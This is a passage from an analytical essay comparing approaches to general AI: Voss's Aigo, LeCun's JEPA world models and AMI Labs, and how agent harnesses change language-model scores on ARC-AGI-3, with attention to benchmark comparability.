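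The current estimate is better in one respect, because outsiders can check whether Voss has hired the people it depends on. Hiring them takes money, and Voss said in an interview for the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that venture capital is hard to raise when investors mostly want generative AI. He was looking for a strategic partner when he published the roadmap, and he plans exclusive deals with industry leaders as the system gets closer to learning on its own. Those partners will presumably want something that works soon, and the same demand earlier led his team to write rules for call centres.

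### Nobody outside has measured it

Voss cites no independent measurement of the new system, and this is the most serious weakness in his case. Without one, a reader can't tell whether Aigo has a general ability to learn or has only learned the kinds of exercises its teachers also use as tests.

He and Jovanović partly answer this by arguing that existing benchmarks are poorly suited to early general systems, because many reward specialised skill or wide knowledge. This is reasonable, since a law exam would be a poor test of a bright four-year-old's intelligence. They add that a good test must account for the system's senses, its curriculum and the theory behind it.

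In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović themselves recommend that an outside party develop the benchmarks, so that a company doesn't test what its system *can* do instead of what it *should* be able to do. The later arrangement, in which the same staff write the lessons and many of the tests, falls short of that advice.

An outside test of Aigo could be inexpensive. A psychologist could invent a simple game and a dozen new words, teach them to Aigo in an hour, and return a week later to check what it remembers and whether it can use the words in a new situation. Because the system runs on one ordinary computer, the company could let her do this in its office without showing her the code. Giving the same test to a current language model with a memory would also show whether Aigo's way of learning has an advantage over storing notes.

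Voss says he will release the technology publicly once the team has fully validated its learning and reasoning. A small company might want to protect its ideas until then, but Aigo is also asking a partner to pay for 50 people. By early October 2026, there was no sign in the general news of new results or a partner, though a private company does not have to announce either.

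## LeCun's modular agent and AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, designed an entire agent around backpropagation, which Voss rejects. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes the agent's six components. LeCun says in the paper that others had already proposed almost all of the ideas behind them. He aimed to assemble these ideas into a consistent whole. In November 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which concentrates on one of the six components, the world model.

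LeCun starts from the observation that people need little practice to learn a new skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a car that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to discover that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. He thinks the teenager learns faster because she already knows a lot about how things move, so she can foresee a skid without experiencing one.

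### The six components

- **Perception** turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a description of the current situation, in the form of a long list of numbers.
- **The world model** fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what will happen next.
- **The cost module** gives any situation, real or predicted, a single number. Lower is better.
- **The actor** proposes sequences of actions and sends commands to the motors.
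- **Short-term memory** holds past, present and predicted situations, along with their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other five to suit the task.

The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, which does the work of pain, hunger or curiosity. Learning can't change it, and LeCun wants it that way so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. The other part, the critic, is a trained network that estimates how high the intrinsic cost will be later. To train it, the agent retrieves a past situation s(τ) from memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time δ later, and reduces the error

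‖IC(s(τ+δ)) − TC(s(τ))‖²

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate. For example, a robot with 15 percent of its battery left isn't in trouble yet. But if its memory shows that the battery was usually flat an hour later, the critic learns to give a low battery a high cost, and the robot heads for the charger early.

### One decision, from camera to motor

Suppose a kitchen robot has to put a cup on a shelf. The configurator focuses perception on the cup and the shelf, and sets the cost to fall as the cup gets closer to its place. Perception encodes the camera image as s[0]. The actor proposes three actions: reach straight for the cup, close the gripper, and lift.

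Before the robot moves, the world model predicts the result of each action in turn, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), so each prediction is the starting point for the next. Here, it predicts that the hand will knock the cup over. The cost module might score the three predicted situations at 4, 9 and 9, for a total of 22.

The actor now looks for a sequence of actions with a lower total cost. Every component in LeCun's design is differentiable, which means software can calculate how a small change in a component's input would change its output. The actor works backwards from the total cost through the world model and finds that starting with the hand a little higher would lower the total. It adjusts the actions, and the world model runs again. After several rounds, the robot has a plan to approach the cup from above, with predicted costs of 4, 3 and 1, or 8 in total.

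The agent carries out only the first action, then looks again. If the cup has slid sideways, the new s[0] reflects the change, and the actor makes a new plan from there. Control engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control. LeCun says his version differs in that the agent learns the world model and the cost function, except for the intrinsic part of the cost, which stays fixed.

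Planning like this occupies the whole agent, because it has only one world model. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, in which a network called a policy chooses an action directly from the situation. The agent trains the policy to reproduce the actions that slow planning chose. Soar's chunking has a similar purpose, but it produces explicit rules with stated conditions rather than an approximation.

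The world model is harder to build than this example suggests, for two reasons. It must represent several possible futures. If a car is approaching a fork, a single prediction that averages left and right would put the car on the grass between the two roads. LeCun adds an input, called a latent variable, to represent information unavailable to the model, so that one value gives the left turn and another gives the right. The world model must also work at several timescales, because people don't plan a journey as a series of muscle movements.

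### Predicting a description instead of a picture

LeCun thinks that training a world model to predict the next frame of a video doesn't work. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports his example of a camera panning across a room. The earlier frames don't show exactly what will come into view, so a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average.

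His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each part of the video into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and a predictor predicts one embedding from another. The system could predict that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash without predicting where each drop will land.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large system of this kind that they built at Meta with LeCun. They take a video y, remove patches from it to get x, and train the system to minimize

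‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the missing patches. The vertical bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over only the missing patches. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a moving average of E's, so it changes slowly. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat Ē's output as a fixed target.

Without those precautions, the system could get a perfect score without learning anything useful about the videos. If the encoder gives every video the embedding (3, 3) and the predictor always outputs (3, 3), the error is |3 − 3| + |3 − 3| = 0, although the system can't tell a falling bottle from an empty room. This failure is called collapse. A system that predicts pixels can't collapse in this way because the video determines the right answer, whereas in a JEPA the encoder helps produce the embedding that the predictor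 has to match.

A slow copy and a stop-gradient prevent training from directly changing the target to make it easier to predict. This works well in practice but doesn't rule out a constant output, which would still have zero error.

Another method, contrastive training, pushes apart the embeddings of things that don't belong together. LeCun argues against it because the number of mismatched examples needed may grow exponentially with the length of the embedding. He prefers to add a term to the objective that penalizes collapse directly. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, write this as

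average of ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) + Ω(f)

where f is the encoder, ℓ measures the difference between the embeddings of two related inputs, and Ω is the penalty. One version requires each number in the embedding to average zero over the training data and have a variance of one, with no correlation between any two of the numbers. A constant has a variance of zero, so it fails the test. The rule about correlation also prevents the encoder from repeating one fact in every position.

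Ignoring detail also has a drawback. If the encoder drops a hairline crack in the cup as unpredictable, the agent can't account for the crack when it plans.

### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues trained their system in two stages. In the first, an encoder with about a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's movements but no labels for which attempts had succeeded. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the embedding of the next video frame for a given arm movement.

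The researchers ran the model on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data, using one low-resolution camera for each arm. The goal was a photograph of the desired result. The software scored each action by the distance between the predicted embedding and the photograph's embedding, with shorter distances scoring better. It chose an action by sampling 800 at random, sampling again around the best ones, and repeating this for ten rounds.

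The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo learned from over a million recordings, while V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from about 23,000. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, ten in each of two laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
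| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that watching video can prepare a system to act, since so little of the training involved a robot. The individual percentages are less reliable, because with 20 trials a measured rate of 65 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 43 and 82 percent. Placing the box also succeeded much more often than grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp, so the two tasks were probably set up or scored differently.

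The researchers also tested LeCun's claim about pixels by planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and simulated ten times as many actions in each round, making it about 150 times faster per simulated action. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports only a 15-fold advantage and describes the conditions as comparable. In the laboratory where both models ran, each had a 20 percent success rate at grasping the box, but Cosmos never picked up and placed either object.

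In that comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action at a time, so it didn't simulate a sequence as the kitchen robot did. For picking up and placing, a person supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, and the software switched between them after a fixed number of steps. Moving a cup took 18 steps, each with 16 seconds of planning, for a total of about five minutes. Assran and colleagues say that the model's predictions get worse further into the future, and that they had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

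### The work of 2026

AMI began with people from this project, including Michael Rabbat, a senior researcher on V-JEPA 2 who became its vice-president for world models. But LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no research results of its own when it announced its funding in March 2026. LeCun and some of AMI's engineers had published VL-JEPA, a model for images and language, in December 2025. It reportedly improved efficiency more than ability, matching the best models of similar size on visual understanding with almost three times fewer decoding operations.

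Two preprints from LeCun's research circle appeared in late May. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that one proved a theoretical result about JEPA, but the other found current world models brittle.

Other work extended the robot experiments, though it is better evidence about JEPA than about AMI. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a JEPA from pixels without training the encoder separately. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales the predictor to 8 billion parameters, about 27 times the size of V-JEPA 2-AC's, and derives scaling laws that predict how the performance of robot world models changes with computation. *LeWAM* (2026) models actions as well as the world and uses gradients to plan, which is closer to LeCun's actor than V-JEPA 2-AC's random sampling is. The paper includes tests on a physical robot.

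*La-JEPA* (2026) reports that a model trained on 20 of 50 simulated tasks succeeded 95.2 percent of the time in standard scenes, but only 56.5 percent of the time when the scenes varied at random. Both figures were well above those of JEPA-WAM, the closest rival in that test. Training the model on all 50 tasks lowered its success rate on the original 20 in varied scenes to 49.9 percent. A general agent should benefit from learning more tasks, but this model was small and may have run out of capacity.

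Balestriero and LeCun published the paper most clearly connected to AMI at the end of October. They measured how closely a model trained only on text agrees with a model trained only on images. For a set of image and caption pairs, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours according to each model, then scored the share of neighbours that the two models had in common. Their text JEPA, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

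They attribute the difference to what each system learns to predict. Their JEPA learns that two captions of the same scene belong together, so it keeps what they share, the scene. A language model predicts the next piece of the same document, so it also has to keep track of the author's wording. In a comparison using the same texts, their method needed 21.6 million training samples to reach about the score that next-word prediction reached with 900 million.

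This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but it is weak evidence about intelligence in general. Even at the better score, the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten, and the texts came from web images, which suits a test of agreement with vision. The test doesn't involve reasoning or planning, and the theory leaves out JEPAs with a learned predictor, the kind used as world models. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quotes an AI influencer's reaction that LeCun was right. The paper's results support his view of how to learn from captions, but they don't show that language models can't reach human-level intelligence.

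### How much of the agent exists

V-JEPA 2-AC is a useful guide to what LeCun and his colleagues have actually joined together.

| Component | In V-JEPA 2-AC | Also in LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A trained video encoder | Several levels of detail, adjusted to the task |
| World model | A predictor of the next embedding, given an action | Several possible futures and timescales |
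| Actor | A search through sampled actions | A trained policy for quick responses |
| Cost | Distance from a photograph that a person supplies | Built-in drives and a trained critic |
| Short-term memory | Recent frames only | A store that the agent can write to and search |
| Configurator | None | A module that sets up the other five |

Perception, a simple world model and a simple actor work together, with a stand-in for the cost module. The searchable memory, the critic and the configurator exist only as proposals. Work on representing several possible futures is only slightly further along. The survey describes a version of JEPA that can do this, but its developers had tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

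The configurator may be the most important gap. LeCun's diagram includes it, but nobody has yet shown how to train one. In the robot experiments, people decided what counted as progress, divided the job into stages and chose when to move on. An agent that could do this for any new task would already have much of what we mean by general intelligence.

Without a memory, V-JEPA 2-AC also has nowhere to store the accountant's correction about the school. Its weights are frozen, which LeCun's supporters criticize in language models.

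### Designed parts with learned contents

It is debatable whether this programme is engineering-first. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an outside commentary, points out that every component except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep neural network trained by gradient descent. The encoder has to learn from a million hours of video that unsupported cups fall, a fact Lenat's staff would have written down.

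Scaling also helped. Assran and colleagues raised their encoder's average score on six visual tests by 4.0 points, of which 1.0 came from more data, 1.5 from more parameters, 0.8 from longer training, and the rest from longer, higher-resolution video. *RoboJEPA* applies these standard scaling methods to the predictor.

On the other hand, LeCun himself calls the design a cognitive architecture. He specifies the components, what passes between them and the order in which they run, regardless of the data. Engineers also write the intrinsic cost by hand. Someone relying on scaling alone would train one large network and expect planning and memory to develop inside it.

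LeCun's approach is probably best described as designing the structure and relying on scaling for the contents. This avoids a problem in neural-symbolic systems, where a logical step gives no gradual signal for training. Gradients can pass through all of his components, so training can use a bad outcome to improve the network that caused it. But he gives up some of the convenience of separate parts. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned to work with one particular encoder's embeddings, so if engineers replaced the encoder, they would have to retrain the predictor too.

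### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code. He told Wired that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His main reason is that they know the world only through text, or through images converted into text-like pieces. He also says they can't predict the consequences of their actions and have no lasting memory of their experience. As evidence, he points to the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars, and he says that no machine can do what a house cat does.

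He supports this by comparing all the text on the internet with what a young child sees. The text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through her eyes, or roughly 1.6 million bytes a second if she was awake for 12 hours a day. LeCun concludes that video can teach children things that text can't, according to The Next Web.

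The comparison shows that video is plentiful, but counting bytes doesn't measure what anyone learns. Much of a child's visual input is nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind miss all of it and still develop general intelligence, although they learn through touch, sound and movement. This suggests that contact with the world may matter more than the amount of video.

A defender of language models could accept everything LeCun says about robots and still argue that the models can lead to AGI. Most programmes define AGI in terms of cognitive tasks, and a system could do the work of a lawyer or a mathematician without being able to load a dishwasher. The models were still improving quickly in 2026. LeCun might answer that thinking about law or mathematics depends on a physical understanding that text can't provide. That would explain a model's failures, but it becomes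 harder to defend as the models do more of this work well.

His own paper with Balestriero also makes the strong form of the claim hard to defend. They describe next-word prediction as "a remarkably inefficient route" to a shared picture of the world, and say that language models come to agree with vision mostly through scale. A route can be inefficient without being a dead end. It may become too expensive before it reaches human-level intelligence, but showing that would require an estimate of the cost.

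AMI has moved towards a milder position. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde*, the company now presents world models as complementary to language models, whereas LeCun had earlier set the two against each other. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said the same. Even V-JEPA 2 needed a language model to answer questions about videos. If the two belong together, LeCun's claim becomes the much more plausible one that language models aren't enough by themselves.

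### Money, products and dates

In March 2026, AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The amount raised is about five times what Cyc cost over 40 years, before adjusting for inflation. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. LeBrun warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product in three months, though an ordinary AI startup might. Tech Times reported that by early June, AMI had about a dozen staff and no product.

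LeCun has been much less specific about when human-level AI will arrive than Goertzel or Voss. His 2022 paper sets no date. Its closest statement to a timeline is that designing and training world models is arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI "over the next decades". His 2026 statements about AMI concern the company's products.

Even those dates vary, and FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* collects several of them. LeCun told Wired that the first models would come "quickly". In July he told the BBC that AMI would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial applications in 2027. He has also indicated there may be no product for about five years. These statements can all be true if factories and other partners get the technology years before the public does.

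Nabla, a health-AI company, has already announced an exclusive partnership to use AMI's models. This is weak evidence of demand, because LeBrun co-founded Nabla.

FutureSearch gives May 2028 as its median date for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface, with an 80 percent range from March 2027 to January 2031. It also gives AMI a 15 percent chance of releasing a world model that beats the leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028. Because the median release date falls after that deadline, the forecast implies less than an even chance that AMI will release anything in time, and therefore a higher chance of success if it does. For example, if the chance of a release before 2028 were 40 percent, the chance of beating the language models given a release would be about 38 percent.

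The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may have affected these numbers. But part of the argument doesn't depend on that belief. AMI sees its models as a complement to language models, so it has little reason to enter a public contest against them, and its early work is going to selected partners. FutureSearch expects AMI's valuation at the end of 2027 to be about $4.5 billion, roughly the March valuation plus the new money, mainly because AMI may not need to raise more by then.

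The October paper came with code and a live demonstration, unlike the theory papers that FutureSearch had counted. It was still a research release from two universities and AMI, and its comparison included language models only up to 72 billion parameters, well short of the leading systems. By early November 2026, there was no news of an AMI product or of a robot running its world model.

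## Systems built around language models

In the commercial agents of 2026, a language model does much of the job that LeCun gave to his configurator. It picks which files to read, which programs to run and when to stop, and a harness carries out its choices. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that a harness is cheaper and faster to change than a model, so a research group that could never train a leading model may still get better results from one by changing its harness.

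### One request from start to finish

A language model only turns text into more text. The harness makes it into an agent by adding five things:

- **Working context:** the text that the model receives each time the harness calls it.
- **Stored memory:** notes and records that stay outside the context until a search brings them in.
- **Tools:** programs that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a web search.
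- **Checks:** tests of a proposed action or a finished result. A check may be ordinary code, a second call to a model, or a person's approval.
- **Control loop:** the code that calls the model, acts on its reply, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

Suppose the accountant asks for the school's schedule of filings. The harness builds the first context from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, and her request. This context lacks the facts needed to answer, so the model outputs a request to search the stored memory for the school. The control loop runs the search and adds two results to the context: an old client record that gives December as the closing date, and a correction from last Tuesday that changes it to June.

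On the second call, the model uses the correction because it is newer, and requests the tax authority's calendar. On the third, it writes a short program to calculate the deadlines, and the harness runs it in an isolated workspace. A check then tests whether the program counted every deadline from the end of June. One deadline still runs from December because the model took it from the old record. The harness adds the error message to the context, the model corrects the program, and the schedule passes the check.

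Finally, the model outputs a request to email the schedule to the school. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that treats such a request as only a proposal. Permission rules determine whether the harness acts, asks the user first or refuses, and a log records what happened. Here the harness asks the accountant, who approves. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool or when the number of steps reaches a limit.

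On a long job, the accumulated text outgrows the context window. The harness then has to drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Either method could lose the June date halfway through the work.

Some harnesses also carry experience from one task to the next. Jin and colleagues mention Reflexion, in which the agent writes comments on its failures and reads them before trying again, and Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft and saves working programs as skills for later use. These agents improve with practice, but the underlying model doesn't change, so it has to find and read the saved files to benefit from them.

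### Old ideas and missing connections

"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" (CoALA), published in 2023, gave researchers a common way to describe agents built around language models. It sorts them by the memories they have, the actions they can take, and the procedure they use to choose an action. Soar, an earlier cognitive architecture, has all three. But two agents can fit the same description and work very differently, since "memory" might mean a saved conversation, a searchable store or a library of programs.

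In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared individual mechanisms in ten older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, with those in 42 modern systems and studies available by 26 July 2026. For each match between an older and a modern mechanism, they recorded where the modern one came from and how much of the older one it reproduces. They rated the degree of reproduction from 0, for a similar label, to 4, for a mechanism that changes how it operates as the agent gains experience.

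Few documented cases have been found of language-model systems inheriting designs from older agent architectures. The clearest are agents that put a language model inside a belief-desire-intention architecture, an older design in which an agent commits to a goal and keeps it until it has reason to reconsider. More often, engineers seem to have reached similar solutions independently. For example, several recent systems learn from results which memories are worth storing, as ACT-R learned which memories to make easier to retrieve. PALADIN sorts tool errors into types and looks up a recovery for each type, which is part of what Soar does at an impasse. Engineers have also reinvented ways for systems to select teams of agents, build up skills, allocate computing resources and ask for help when uncertain.

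Fan and Lan think that what is missing now is mostly the connections between mechanisms. They list five:

- A single rule for memory that weighs how accessible an item is, how long retrieval takes and how much the item would help the next action.
- A way to identify the type of failure, solve it in a protected workspace, and turn the solution into a rule with stated conditions.
- A small shared workspace in which pieces of information compete for attention, with the results influencing later competitions.
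- A lasting commitment to a goal, with explicit conditions for reconsidering it and the power to change methods without changing the goal.
- One estimate of uncertainty that follows a decision through planning and action, and controls how much effort to spend and when to stop.

The second is Soar's use of impasses and chunking. If the tax authority's website fails, an ordinary harness adds the error to the context and the model tries something else. The model might then save the note "use the PDF calendar instead". Soar would leave the half-finished schedule untouched while it solved the problem, then save the solution as a rule that included the conditions that made it work. The note has no conditions, so next year the agent might use an out-of-date PDF.

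The gaps exist partly because different teams build the memory, the tools and the scheduler, and design each one to be replaceable. A replaceable memory can't easily share a control rule with the scheduler, though supporters of integration usually count this modularity as an advantage.

Fan and Lan acknowledge that one person assigned the review's codes, which they call provisional, and that they didn't attempt an exhaustive search. They originally identified six gaps, but found that a system called GraSP had already closed one by combining skill selection, checking, repair and a fallback plan. They don't claim that closing the other five would make agents better. Soar has had the second connection for decades and is still narrow, so adding it to a language model might improve reliability more than breadth.

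### Games without instructions

To measure what a harness contributes, researchers need tasks that the model can't solve from memory. ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built a set of 135 games for this purpose and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with a few controls. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

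The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline, roughly the median for people who finished the same level:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

with a maximum of 1.15. If people need 20 moves and an AI needs 40, it scores 25 percent. Later levels count more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, and so on. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes the first three at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or about 29 percent. If it needed twice as many moves on each of those levels, it would score about 7 percent.

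Neither thinking nor running programs counts as a move, so a harness that lets the model analyse its past moves with code gives it a large advantage over a player who can only learn by pressing buttons.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a competition. ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier, so scores on different sets aren't directly comparable. A score of 100 percent is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

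When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two later models failed. The models often noticed what a control did but couldn't use that to work out how the game worked. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another in 37 moves with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then kept that idea on the second level and never recovered.

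### One model in several harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and 13.3 percent on the public ones. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute these low scores partly to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began dropping the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

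Bigio and Sanders kept the model fixed and changed both features. Their harness retained the reasoning and summarised old context instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while its output fell to about a sixth. They published one score for the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the official score understates its model's ability, though ARC Prize later saw a similar effect with another OpenAI model.

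Other teams have put Sol in more elaborate harnesses. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that gives the model a Python workspace and a memory. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can write files and run programs. Jens Lehmann, Sahar Vahdati and a colleague developed the Tycho harness for these games.

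| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's original harness | 13.3% |
| With reasoning retained and old context summarised | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's harness | 85.1% |
| Codex, with a written description of each game | 96.0% |
| Codex, with a tested simulation of each game | 98.8% |
| Tycho | 100% |

Different teams produced these scores under different conditions, and the teams behind the later ones could study the games while they worked. OpenAI also released Sol after the public games came out, so its training may have included material about them. But familiarity with the games can't explain the whole difference between 13 and 96 percent, because every row uses the same model. The largest gains came with the ability to write and run code, which the scoring does not penalize.

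### Astra on two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a better case because one organisation, ARC Prize, ran both harnesses on games that outsiders can't see. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for retaining private reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize tested six settings for how much reasoning the model does.

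| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted rise from 62.7 to 99.9 percent compares the best result on each harness, and the two runs used different effort settings. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

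With effort set to none, the Provider Adapter should have little private reasoning to preserve. The gain of 61.5 points at that setting suggests that how it keeps the game's history also matters a great deal. Oddly, low effort did worse than none on the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which that harness does keep.

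The model also matters a lot. On the Standard harness, changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the semi-private score from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which changes both the model and the harness.

How much of the 92.1-point rise is attributed to the model and how much to the harness depends on which change comes first. If the model changes first, it adds 54.9 points and the harness adds 37.2. ARC Prize's post has no score for Sol with the Provider Adapter, but if the harness nearly tripled Sol's score, as it did on the public games, that score would be 22.5 percent. Changing the harness first would then add 14.7 points and changing the model would add the other 77.4, so the harness's share of the rise would fall from 40 to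 16 percent.

The 100-point ceiling also makes the results harder to interpret. Astra scored 62.7 at maximum effort on the Standard harness, so another harness could have added at most 37.3 points. With the Provider Adapter, the scores at all six effort settings are within about three points of one another. This could mean that extra reasoning hardly helps, or that the games are too easy to show the difference.

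The two gains also overlap because OpenAI trains its models with these features. OpenAI says its models learn to reason privately, keep that reasoning in the conversation, and continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. The Standard harness removes something Astra was trained to rely on, so part of the apparent harness gain comes from the model's training. ARC Prize still has a good reason to use the Standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies, and now reports both results.

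Components within a harness can depend on each other in the same way. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports ablations on a nine-billion-parameter model. On new tasks, a ledger and a file of lessons together raised the score by 0.092 over the bare model. The ledger without the lessons raised it by only 0.016, which is within the noise. The lessons without the ledger and the controls that depend on it lowered the score by 0.053. This is a small measured example of synergy, since the pair gained about 0.13 more than the sum of their separate effects. Goertzel's loop could wrongly reject a component like this ledger if it tested the ledger without the lessons.

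For the same reason, a ranking of models may not hold when the harness changes. *Mingbird* (2026) summarises several comparisons from that year. In one, changing the harness shifted a single model's score by up to 28 points on a test of general assistants. In another, which covered 66 configurations, the order of the models could reverse.

### The claim of 99.95 percent

The boldest claim for a harness comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.16 percent with its 99.95 percent in Strands' own harness, and concludes that a lot of intelligence goes unused without a harness.

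In the harness, a program writes every board and move to a log file. When the agent has no planned moves left, the program calls Opus 5, which searches the log, writes and runs scripts to test its ideas, and saves a list of moves. The program checks the list, plays the moves and adds the results to the log. Over 25 games, the agent wrote 734 scripts.

The 25 games are fairly clearly the public ones. *Schema* (2026) explains that outside teams test on the 25 public games because ARC Prize doesn't release the semi-private and private games for general academic use. Official scores never use the public set. The 30.16 and 99.95 percent scores therefore come from different games as well as different harnesses, and the public games are easier.

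It is harder to establish whether Strands tuned its harness on these games. The post doesn't mention how many attempts the team made or what it changed between them. The basic loop comes from *PRO-LONG* (2026), a method of keeping a complete log and searching it with code. Its developers had helped ARC Prize test the games early on. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Strands agents that used the loop unmodified, but with prompts that varied between runs. If the headline result came from a similar series, the team could have chosen a prompt that suited the public games.

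Tuning can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 percent with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize has also released a harness that scores 100 percent on the public set by replaying human moves.

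The Strands harness is much more general than that. A log and a search tool contain no solution to any particular game, and *PRO-LONG* also reports strong results on NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. Strands has published its code, so ARC Prize could test it on the hidden games. Until that happens, its result is good evidence that Opus 5 can solve the public games with the right tools, but weak evidence about how it would do on unfamiliar ones.

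### Whether better models make the harness unnecessary

A defender of scaling could accept all these harness gains but argue that they don't last. On 3 February 2026, a system that Johan Land had engineered around existing models had the top score, 72.9 percent, on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles with fixed examples. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was reported at 84.6 percent on 12 February, ending Land's lead after at most nine days.

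This example is weaker than it looks because Deep Think isn't simply a larger model, but a mode that uses extra computation on each problem. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads the first stage of Gemini 3's training, has said his team is "building a system" rather than a model, according to *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence*. Deep Think's training may also have included similar puzzles. ARC Prize found Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

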